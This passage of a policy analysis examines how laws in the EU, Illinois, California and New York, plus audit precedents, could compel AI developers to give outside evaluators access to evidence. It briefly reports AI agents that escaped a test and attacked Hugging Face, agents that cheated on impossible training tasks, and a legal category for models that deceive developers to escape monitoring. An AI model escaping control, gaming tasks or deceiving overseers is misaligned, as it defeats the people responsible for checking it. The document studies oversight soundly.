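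They would first establish what happened, as the investigators did at OpenAI, and then look for the root cause. They would ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause or only make the same incident less likely to recur. For instance, an agent that no longer breaks into Hugging Face might still cheat in other ways if its training had rewarded cheating.

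To answer these questions, METR proposed that investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search training data with AI tools to see how often similar incidents occurred during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers would retrain a model without part of its training data and see whether its behaviour changed. If agents trained without a certain set of impossible tasks no longer cheated, those tasks would be a likely cause. Such tests could be expensive for a large model, and they would expose some of the training information that developers guard most closely.

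The investigators at OpenAI eventually got the interviews and most of the transcripts for one week, but they didn't examine the training data or run the main model. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI can be understood as that narrower kind of investigation. OpenAI said it had encrypted the main model, so a later investigation could probably still test it if OpenAI allowed that.

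## Duties and penalties in law

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's consent because they had no legal right to its evidence. The EU and several American states now require AI developers to disclose safety information, but mostly to governments or the public. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to make developers open their records to a private auditor. None of the AI laws below expressly lets a private evaluator sue for information it should have received.

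The last row of the table is a law on online platforms, included because it already obliges companies to cooperate with private auditors.

| Law | What the company owes, and to whom | By when | What the evaluator owes | Enforcer and heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and access to models, to the European Commission or its appointed experts | The date in each request | Independence, security and secrecy, if appointed | Commission: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
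| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Necessary materials, to an auditor the developer hires | Yearly audits from 2028; no date for the materials | A signed report on compliance, methods and conflicts of interest | Attorney General: $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework; incident reports to the state | Incidents within 72 hours, from 2027 | Nothing | Attorney General: $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
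| California SB 813 | Nothing | No date | Yearly reports on methods and funding, if the state designates it | State agency: loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | No date | Registration from 2029; a report that lists gaps in access | State agency: removal from the register |
| EU Digital Services Act | Data, premises and answers, to an auditor the platform hires | Yearly audits | Confidentiality and a reasoned opinion | Commission: 6% of worldwide turnover |

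### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a developer of a general-purpose model for the technical documents that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge the developer's compliance. Each request must specify the information and set a deadline.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. Like any evaluator, officials may not know what to ask for. To help with this, the Commission's AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures before demanding access.

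The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules on access. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can include "all levels of access granted to employees". Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that weights and source code were already in the draft, so developers did not get them removed. The Commission could therefore order employee-level access about a month before Amodei offered it voluntarily.

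The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand model weights unless the evaluation calls for them. Each decision must name the technical means, conditions and time limit for access. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which would stop a developer from complying through a connection too slow to be useful. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

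The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Bucknall and colleagues had argued that existing arrangements mostly protected the developer, whereas this power protects the evaluator. But Anthropic found the break-ins during Irregular's tests by reading its own records, so the Commission would be wise to leave some network monitoring on.

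In return, appointed experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have excluded METR and Apollo Research, and probably most other evaluators with experience of unreleased models. Developers can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert fails to meet the independence or security requirements.

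Experts report their findings to the Commission. The rules set no deadline for warning the developer about a dangerous flaw, but they don't appear to prevent the Commission from passing on a warning. A developer that faces a fine can see the Commission's file only after it receives preliminary findings, and then has at least 21 days to reply. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the file without redactions, provided they don't share the contents with the developer.

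Companies in these proceedings must also justify their confidentiality claims. The Commission can ask a company to do this document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each removed passage. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

Article 101 covers three failures to share: ignoring a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and refusing access to a model. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless omission can be enough. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It has five years to impose a fine, and the period restarts whenever it takes an investigative step, such as requesting documents. The total cannot exceed ten years, unless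 the case goes to the EU's courts, which extends the limit.

The implementing rules also allow interim measures in urgent cases. If the evidence on its face shows an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case.

A private evaluator can use these powers only if the Commission appoints it. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a formal complaint against the model's developer, and the Commission's scientific panel can raise an alert. An evaluator at METR or Apollo could write to the Commission about a misleading answer but has no comparable formal right to complain, and a confidentiality agreement might discourage the evaluator from writing.

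### The code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models, but it doesn't expressly require them to use outside evaluators. The expectation that they do so comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while Meta has to show this another way.

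Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. They also agree to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, and its examples of access include helpful-only versions and the model's chain of thought. The evaluators in turn must be technically skilled, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

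A developer needs no outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

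Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators behave responsibly, for example by following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts were much more restrictive because they required written approval for publication and set no time limit, but they concerned testing before release.

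An evaluator can't sue a signatory for breaking these promises, because the company doesn't make them to any particular evaluator. The Commission can act, but it can't fine a company just for departing from a voluntary code. It would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under the Act, such as the duty to test the model properly. SecureBio's five business days with GPT-6 Astra could be evidence in such a case, but OpenAI could reply that 20 days is only an example and that other teams had longer.

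### What Illinois requires from 2028

In the United States, the most important law for private auditors is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It applies most heavily to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

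From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it, and reported on its models as the Act requires.

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. This right has several gaps.

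One uncertainty is what the Act's word "materials" covers. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge before staff use it widely. The auditor can ask for the test reports and the emails approving the model's use. If the reports look odd, the auditor may want to question the staff who ran the tests or try the model itself. The Act mentions neither interviews nor access to models. A court might decide that a model counts as material, but an auditor couldn't rely on that before a ruling.

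The Act also sets no deadline for handing over materials. A company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but could take months to answer the auditor's questions.

The security rules could cause more trouble. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, a company may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and require the auditor to work on the company's premises. Each restriction can be sensible, but together they could have made the Hugging Face investigation impossible, because the investigators had to analyse the transcripts with AI and check them against the agents' message board. The Illinois Act doesn't expressly prohibit restrictions that prevent the auditor from doing its work, whereas the EU's implementing rules forbid constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

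If a company refuses access, the auditor can't sue under the Act, which creates no private right of action. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties. The Act lists failing to have an auditor perform the required audit as a violation, but it doesn't separately list refusing the auditor's requests. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials doesn't satisfy the Act. The company could answer that it hired a qualified auditor, disagreed about what was necessary and published the resulting report.

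The Attorney General may also have trouble finding out whether a company withheld information from its auditor. The auditor's report must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to list what it asked for and didn't get. The state then receives only a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, even though the company must keep it for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The legislature did foresee that officials might obtain one, since it exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. To get one, officials would probably need to use their general powers of investigation, and they would need a reason to open an investigation.

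The company also chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor that demands many documents could lose next year's contract to one that demands fewer.

In return for access, the auditor must disclose its staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that leaks secrets or misses an obvious failure. The auditor's duty of confidentiality comes from whatever terms the developer imposes, so the developer would have to sue for breach of contract.

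### Illinois on false statements and incidents

The Illinois Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. This may help evaluators who aren't auditors, because the clause isn't limited to public statements. If a large developer falsely attested to Apollo Research that it monitored all its agents, the Attorney General could argue that the attestation broke the law, even though Apollo was working under a voluntary agreement. The developer would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The prohibition and the defence make a written attestation, with a record of the search behind it, more valuable to both sides.

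Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They don't have to tell evaluators. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, so this clause doesn't require corrections. Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins changed considerably between July and September, and a developer in that position could leave its original account on file.

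The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth category, but lawyers could dispute that.

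The Act protects employees who report dangers only if they report to certain people. These include the state, federal authorities and managers with authority over the employee, but not auditors or evaluators. The Act would therefore probably not protect an OpenAI engineer who told METR about a serious danger through an unapproved channel, although the engineer could safely tell the Attorney General.

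### California, New York and Washington

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither gives auditors any access. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". It states that no company has to hire one or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

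SB 813 places duties on the evaluator. A designated organisation must report to the state each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. These rules address developers' worry about whom to trust with their secrets, but not evaluators' need for information.

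The law does give developers one reason to volunteer for an audit, which is that it could serve as evidence of care if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. The fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is relevant to such a case, though not conclusive. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have had a state commission set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law includes neither standard.

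The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Auditors can't audit their own work, negotiate for a job at the company during the audit, or assign anyone who had a major role in the audited subject at the company within the past year. They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

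An auditor's report under AB 1405 must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available", which Illinois does not explicitly require. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. If a developer refuses to supply evidence, it might be the only one to read the auditor's record of that refusal.

A 2025 version of the bill barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the legislature's summary of the final law no longer mentions this. Developers therefore still have to rely on contracts to keep auditors from disclosing such information. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

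AB 1405 may cover some evaluators who don't expect it to. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a review of whether a developer follows its framework could count as an audit of controls needed to comply with state law. METR might have to register before doing such a review, but a team that only tests a model's hacking ability probably would not.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but doesn't require an outside audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, it expressly bars private lawsuits, as the Illinois Act does. An evaluator in New York can use what a developer publishes, and can tell the authorities if it knows the publication is false, but it can't use the law to obtain the underlying tests.

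Federal legislators are also considering independent audits, according to DLA Piper, which cites a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting its officials designate equivalent federal rules that developers could follow instead of the state's own. Those rules would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the ones in Illinois. But Congress could also override state law and remove the Illinois audits without replacing them.

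### The example of online platforms

Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates.

Article 37 is much more explicit about cooperation than the Illinois provisions. A platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's oral and written questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. Failing to cooperate is itself a breach of the Act, and the Commission can fine a platform for it. The Illinois provisions do not expressly make failure to cooperate a breach that can be fined.

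The auditor must keep information confidential, even after the audit ends, but under the Act this duty must not harm the audit or hinder transparency and supervision. If necessary, the platform can remove confidential parts from the published report, while regulators receive the full version. This avoids the problem DLA Piper identified in Illinois, where officials may see only what the public sees.

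An auditor that couldn't examine something has to explain why in its report. If the auditor makes recommendations after an opinion that isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt an implementation report that either describes what it has done to follow them or justifies doing something else. Auditors must not do other work for the platform related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it.

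In some of the first audit reports, which came out in late 2024, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. A right to see the evidence therefore didn't guarantee an opinion on the most disputed subjects. The auditors may have been reluctant to contradict a regulator, or to give it findings to use against a paying client.

Platforms also have duties, separate from the audits, to share data with outside researchers. In December 2025, after a two-year case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. If an evaluator had needed that data to judge an AI model before its release, the model would have been on sale for most of those two years.

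The comparison with AI is imperfect because platform auditors mainly examine established services and legal compliance, while an AI evaluator may need to test an unreleased model that changes every week. The drafting problem is still largely the same. Illinois could copy the duties to answer questions, avoid obstruction and give regulators the full report, without requiring developers to disclose anything more publicly.

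### Arguments for and against compulsion

The best argument for legal compulsion is that it covers developers who would never invite an evaluator. Contracts and pledges, including those in the White House Accord, bind only companies that agree to them. A common rule would also protect the companies that cooperate. If one developer gives evaluators four months and a rival gives them five days, the first spends more and is more likely to face unfavorable findings. A legal minimum would narrow that difference.

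Compulsion could also make evaluators less dependent on good relations with developers, a dependence that Wijk and colleagues acknowledged. An expert appointed by the Commission has less reason to worry about future invitations, since the developer doesn't decide who is appointed next. But an Illinois auditor will have nearly as much reason to worry as METR did, because the developer can choose another auditor every year.

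Opponents object that nobody yet knows how to audit AI properly. Citizen Portal reports that, at a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits. She has a point, since Illinois requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards" and none yet exist for the safety of frontier models. But her objection applies less to compulsory access than to compulsory verdicts. A developer can hand over its monitoring logs before experts agree on how to grade them, and experts will find it hard to develop good standards without seeing such records.

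Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois counts as large 1 per cent of its revenue, and OpenAI or Google a far smaller share. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger constraint. Auditing every large developer each year could take the best researchers at small organisations such as METR away from harder questions. Large accounting and consulting firms have the staff, but they often sell other services to the same companies. To limit duplicated work, the agency under SB 813 is to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

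Security deserves more consideration. Someone who copies a model's weights has effectively stolen the model, and EU rules allow outside experts to access them. Even a careful evaluator can make mistakes, as METR did when it accidentally exposed developers' data in 2026. Evaluators should usually work with the weights on the developer's own computers, as most already do. The law should then forbid the developer from using security as an excuse to block the work. The EU has such a rule, and Illinois should add one.

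Trade secrets are easier to protect, because giving information to an auditor who must keep it confidential doesn't make it public. Developers are right to want penalties for auditors who leak, and the American laws barely address this. But a company with a legal right to redact can also use it to hide embarrassing facts. Illinois requires a company to describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as it safely can, and the Commission can go further by rejecting a claim the company fails to support.

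The remaining objection is that AI changes faster than legislation. A law that listed today's records would soon miss important ones, as happened with the January 2026 list of Charnock and colleagues. A law with only general wording, such as "reasonably necessary", would go out of date more slowly but lead to disputes over its meaning. The EU combines the two approaches. The Act gives the Commission a general power, and each decision specifies the access, conditions and deadline for one evaluation. If developers start keeping a new kind of record next year, the Commission can request it without a new law.

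Illinois could achieve something similar by letting a state official settle disputes between a developer and its auditor within a few days. The official would decide whether a particular log was reasonably necessary and set a date for handing it over. Refusing would then breach a specific order, which is much easier to prove than a failure to provide whatever was reasonably necessary.

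## Which sanctions would work

Proof of a breach is useful only if someone can then penalize the party responsible. An evaluator is often the first outsider to notice that a developer has withheld something, but it has little power to penalize the developer. The developer can end the evaluator's access in minutes by closing its accounts, while the evaluator can only object, publish what its contract allows, or leave.

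Even a government body can lose access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The institute normally tests models before release, but only by agreement, so it could not require access.

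### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a developer only if its size, multiplied by the chance that someone detects, proves and punishes the withholding, exceeds the gain *G*.

For a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent, the rate in Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, would cost $600 million. If an evaluator detects half of all failures to share, and a tenth of those lead to a fine, the developer is fined for 5 per cent of its failures and pays an average of $30 million per failure.

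Suppose the developer has a test result that would delay a launch by a week. If the product will earn $5 billion a year, the delay costs about $96 million. The developer would gain $66 million on average by hiding the result.

Legislators could remove that advantage by raising the fine to $1.92 billion, almost 10 per cent of turnover, or by leaving it at $600 million and raising the combined chance from 5 to 16 per cent. Raising the chance is usually better, because a regulator may hesitate to impose an enormous fine over a missing document. A sanction that followed 80 per cent of failures would need to cost the developer only $120 million.

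These figures are rough. The $96 million is probably too high for a week's delay, since some customers would just start paying a week later. But a bad result could delay a launch by months or lower the price of a stock market listing. The calculation also assumes that someone at the company weighs the costs. An engineer who leaves a file out of a folder may not be thinking about fines.

### The threat to leave

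An evaluator can refuse to work with a developer again as soon as it notices a breach, so refusal is much more likely than a fine. The developer would then lose future evaluations that customers, insurers and regulators would have believed.

Let *n* be the chance that the evaluator notices, *V* the yearly value to the developer of credible evaluations, and *L* the number of years it would take to find an equally credible replacement. Ignoring the fact that later losses count for less, the threat to leave deters withholding if

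*n* × *V* × *L* > *G*,

where *G* is again the gain from withholding. If *n* is one half, *V* is $60 million and *G* is $96 million, the developer would have to go without a replacement for more than 3.2 years. If it could find one in six months, its expected loss would be only $15 million.

The threat therefore fails when a more compliant evaluator is available. The replacement can be worse, provided the public can't tell the difference. Commercial ties make compliance more likely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may be scrupulous, but a company that could sell itself to a developer for that much has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

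The threat also fails when the evaluator needs access more than the developer needs that evaluator. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, yet its investigators admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack.

In a more recent case, Apollo Research wrote on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced work at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo still plans to publish its reports.

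Accepting the pilot may well have been right, because six people inside OpenAI for four months can learn things no outsider could. But other developers can now see that an evaluator may call a level of access necessary and then accept less.

Evaluators could make themselves harder to replace by borrowing a rule from financial auditing. In the United States, before a new auditor accepts the work, it must ask the previous one about disagreements with management and the reasons for the change. The previous auditor needs the client's permission to answer, and a refusal is a warning sign. Evaluators could adopt the same rule without a new law, as long as their contracts allowed them to reply. An agreement among all evaluators not to work with any developer that mistreated one of them would be a stronger deterrent, but competition authorities might treat it as an illegal boycott.

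### Comparing sanctions on developers

The people who can impose the harshest sanctions are unlikely to learn of a breach, while the evaluator, who is likely to learn of it, can impose only the mildest.

| Sanction | Who can trigger it | Proof needed | Would they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scope limitation | The evaluator, if its contract allows | None beyond the record of requests | Often, since it can keep its access |
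| Refusal to give a conclusion | The evaluator | None | Sometimes, though months of work may then seem wasted |
| Withdrawal | The evaluator | None | Rarely, since it loses its access |
| Report to a regulator | The evaluator or an employee | Reasonable grounds | Rarely, for fear of a lawsuit or dismissal |
| Loss of insurance | The insurer | None at renewal | Only if it treats evaluations as evidence of risk |
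| Loss of government contracts | The purchasing agency | Depends on the contract | Unlikely if it depends on the model |
| Fine | A regulator or court | Full legal proof | In serious cases, often years later |
| Delayed release | The company's board or a regulator | Depends on the rules | Rarely, because of the cost |

#### Scope limitations and missing conclusions

Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Evaluators are most likely to use this sanction, and the Hugging Face investigators received much better data after describing gaps in their drafts. But a contract can weaken it. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and under its agreement it cannot publish results about such models.

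Readers may also stop noticing limitations if every report contains several pages of them. A short statement on the first page would help. It could say that the evaluator received everything it needed, that missing evidence weakened a named conclusion, or that the evaluator couldn't reach any conclusion.

Researchers at the safety group Nightingale told EconoTimes that Apollo's limited access could leave it unable to reach a definitive result. If so, Apollo should say that plainly rather than write a cautious sentence that OpenAI could quote as reassurance. OpenAI can release a model without Apollo's conclusion, so withholding one would still put little pressure on OpenAI unless customers, insurers or a regulator were waiting for it.

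#### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer can charge a developer more, or refuse cover, if an evaluator's report has gaps, without having to prove that the developer broke a duty. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer substantial discounts to companies that undergo credible outside assessments.

The insurance market isn't ready to enforce these duties. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. They ask governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. They expect insurance to help most with the everyday risks of systems in use, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers will also find it hard to set a price, because a single failure could affect thousands of policyholders at once. The richest developers might go without cover.

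Governments could start using their purchasing as a sanction sooner. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Longpre and colleagues, in the paper on flaw reports that Johnson summarises, similarly ask governments to favour systems that outsiders can evaluate. The best time to apply the rule is before the purchase, when an agency can refuse to sign until the evaluator confirms that it received the listed evidence. Once the agency's staff depend on a model, cancelling the contract would hurt the agency too. This sanction wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to governments.

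#### Rewards for employees

A developer's employees often know about a failure to share information long before the evaluator does. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for whistleblowers who reveal that a company has misled its auditors. Under American securities law, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, which would be at least $60 million on a $600 million fine.

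A reward on that scale could raise the chance of detection considerably, even if the evaluator suspected nothing. It could also tempt an employee to let a small failure grow into a large one before reporting it. A law could reduce the reward for anyone who delayed and deny it to anyone who took part in the deception.

#### Delaying the release

Delaying a model's release is the sanction that best fits the usual reason for withholding evidence, which is to save time. In the example, the developer hid a result to save a week. If it couldn't release the model until the evaluator had received the listed evidence, hiding a listed document would delay the release. Nobody would have to prove bad faith, because the release would depend only on whether the evidence had arrived.

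It is hard to decide whom to trust with the power to stop a launch. An evaluator with this power could cost the developer $96 million a week by working slowly or making unreasonable demands. Its power should therefore cover only items both sides listed at the start, and an arbitrator should quickly settle any disagreement. A regulator could also hold the power, but it would have to act within days to be useful.

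OpenAI already has an internal body that could do this. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee can therefore act on evidence the public won't see. But it is part of the organisation it oversees, and no outsider can make it act.

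A ban on release also has no effect on a model that the developer is content to use only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so delaying a launch would not have stopped them. For such models, the equivalent sanction would be to pause the training run or internal use that the missing evidence is about.

### Sanctions on evaluators

A developer can already punish an evaluator that leaks its secrets by refusing to work with it again. The main problem is that the developer can do the same, without giving a reason, to an honest evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding.

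Contract claims distinguish better between the two cases, because a court would ask what the evaluator had promised. But even a weak claim could frighten a small organisation, since a long lawsuit against a frontier developer could use up its funds. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may decline to examine the riskiest systems because they could owe far more than they have. Their example is a company that sues over an honest audit after its share price falls.

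A cap on damages for honest mistakes would reduce that fear. The cap shouldn't apply to an evaluator's employee who sells a developer's secrets, or to an evaluator that ignored the security measures it had promised. The developer would still bear part of the loss from an accidental leak, but it can limit that loss by keeping the most valuable material on its own computers.

Loss of accreditation would be fairer than exclusion by a single developer if an independent body made the decision. That body could examine the evidence, hear both sides and protect an evaluator that had done nothing more than publish unfavourable findings. Loss of accreditation would also protect developers better, since an evaluator that had leaked one company's secrets would lose access to the others. California's new laws provide for something similar.

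The punishment should still be proportionate. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud. In 2002, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist.

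After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, German regulators fined its auditor, EY's German firm, €500,000. They also barred the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years, but let it keep its existing clients. A similarly limited penalty would suit AI, where permanently losing one evaluator could leave nobody qualified to do its work.

### What financial auditors can demand

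Company audits are the best-tested model for a duty to share information with a private examiner. Under section 499 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor has a right of access to a company's accounting records at all times. The auditor can also require the company's officers and employees, its UK subsidiaries, and people who have since left the company to provide whatever information or explanations the auditor thinks necessary. Under section 500, the auditor can require a parent company to take all reasonable steps to obtain information from a subsidiary abroad.

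The auditor decides what is necessary, whereas OpenAI decides what Transluce may see.

Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give the auditor a materially misleading, false or deceptive statement in answer to a question the auditor is entitled to ask. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Delaying an answer is a separate, lesser offence, unless it wasn't reasonably practicable to provide the information.

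Prosecutions for misleading an auditor seem to be rare, but even a small chance of two years in prison can deter an engineer from lying. The engineer gains perhaps a bonus from a lie that may be worth $96 million to the company. Personal liability also gives staff a good reason to refuse when a manager asks them to mislead an evaluator.

The Companies Act also requires directors to volunteer information. In their annual report, they must state that, as far as each of them is aware, the auditor has all the relevant information, and that they have taken the steps they should have taken to find out. A director who knowingly or recklessly allows a false statement into the report can commit an offence. The directors' statement covers more than most attestations by AI developers, which cover only the questions the evaluator thought to ask.

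American law also protects auditors from pressure. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, has said that a company could break its rule by, for example, threatening to cancel an auditor's contract because the auditor objects to its accounting. In most places, no comparable rule bars an AI developer from threatening to end an evaluator's access over an unwelcome finding.

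#### When the auditor can't see enough

An international standard, ISA 705, sets out what an auditor must do if management restricts its work. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction and, if that fails, tells the board. It then looks for another way to get the evidence. If it still can't, its response depends on how much could be wrong:

- If the possible errors are material but confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that area.
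- If they could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns where the law allows and it is practicable to do so. Otherwise it issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that it can't say whether the accounts are right.

Under a related standard, auditors must not accept work on terms that would force them to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires them to. A similar rule for evaluators would have strengthened Apollo's position in negotiations with OpenAI. Apollo could have replied that its profession didn't allow it to accept terms that might prevent it from reaching a conclusion, and OpenAI would have expected the same answer from any other accredited evaluator.

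Brundage and colleagues cite ISA 705 to argue that when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning it should assume the hidden evidence is unfavourable. This resembles how an evaluator should treat silence in Dye's model, but it goes beyond a disclaimer. Under ISA 705, an auditor needs evidence of serious errors before it can declare the accounts wrong. Evaluators can reasonably become more suspicious after an unexplained refusal, but their reports should separate what they suspect from what they found.

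#### Why companies fear a missing opinion

An auditor that refuses to give a listed company a clean opinion withholds something the company can't easily do without. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't accept annual accounts if the auditor has declined to give an opinion on them, and lenders often require a clean opinion.

In October 2024, for example, EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, because it could no longer rely on what management told it. The company's shares fell by about a third in a day. Super Micro found another auditor within a month, and a board committee reported no evidence of fraud. The resignation still cost shareholders billions of dollars, although EY had proved nothing in court.

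Auditors also have some protection against dismissal. In a British company, only the shareholders, not the directors, can remove an auditor mid-term. They must vote at a meeting for which they have had special notice, and the auditor can make its case to them in writing. An AI developer's managers, by contrast, can end an evaluator's engagement without telling anyone else.

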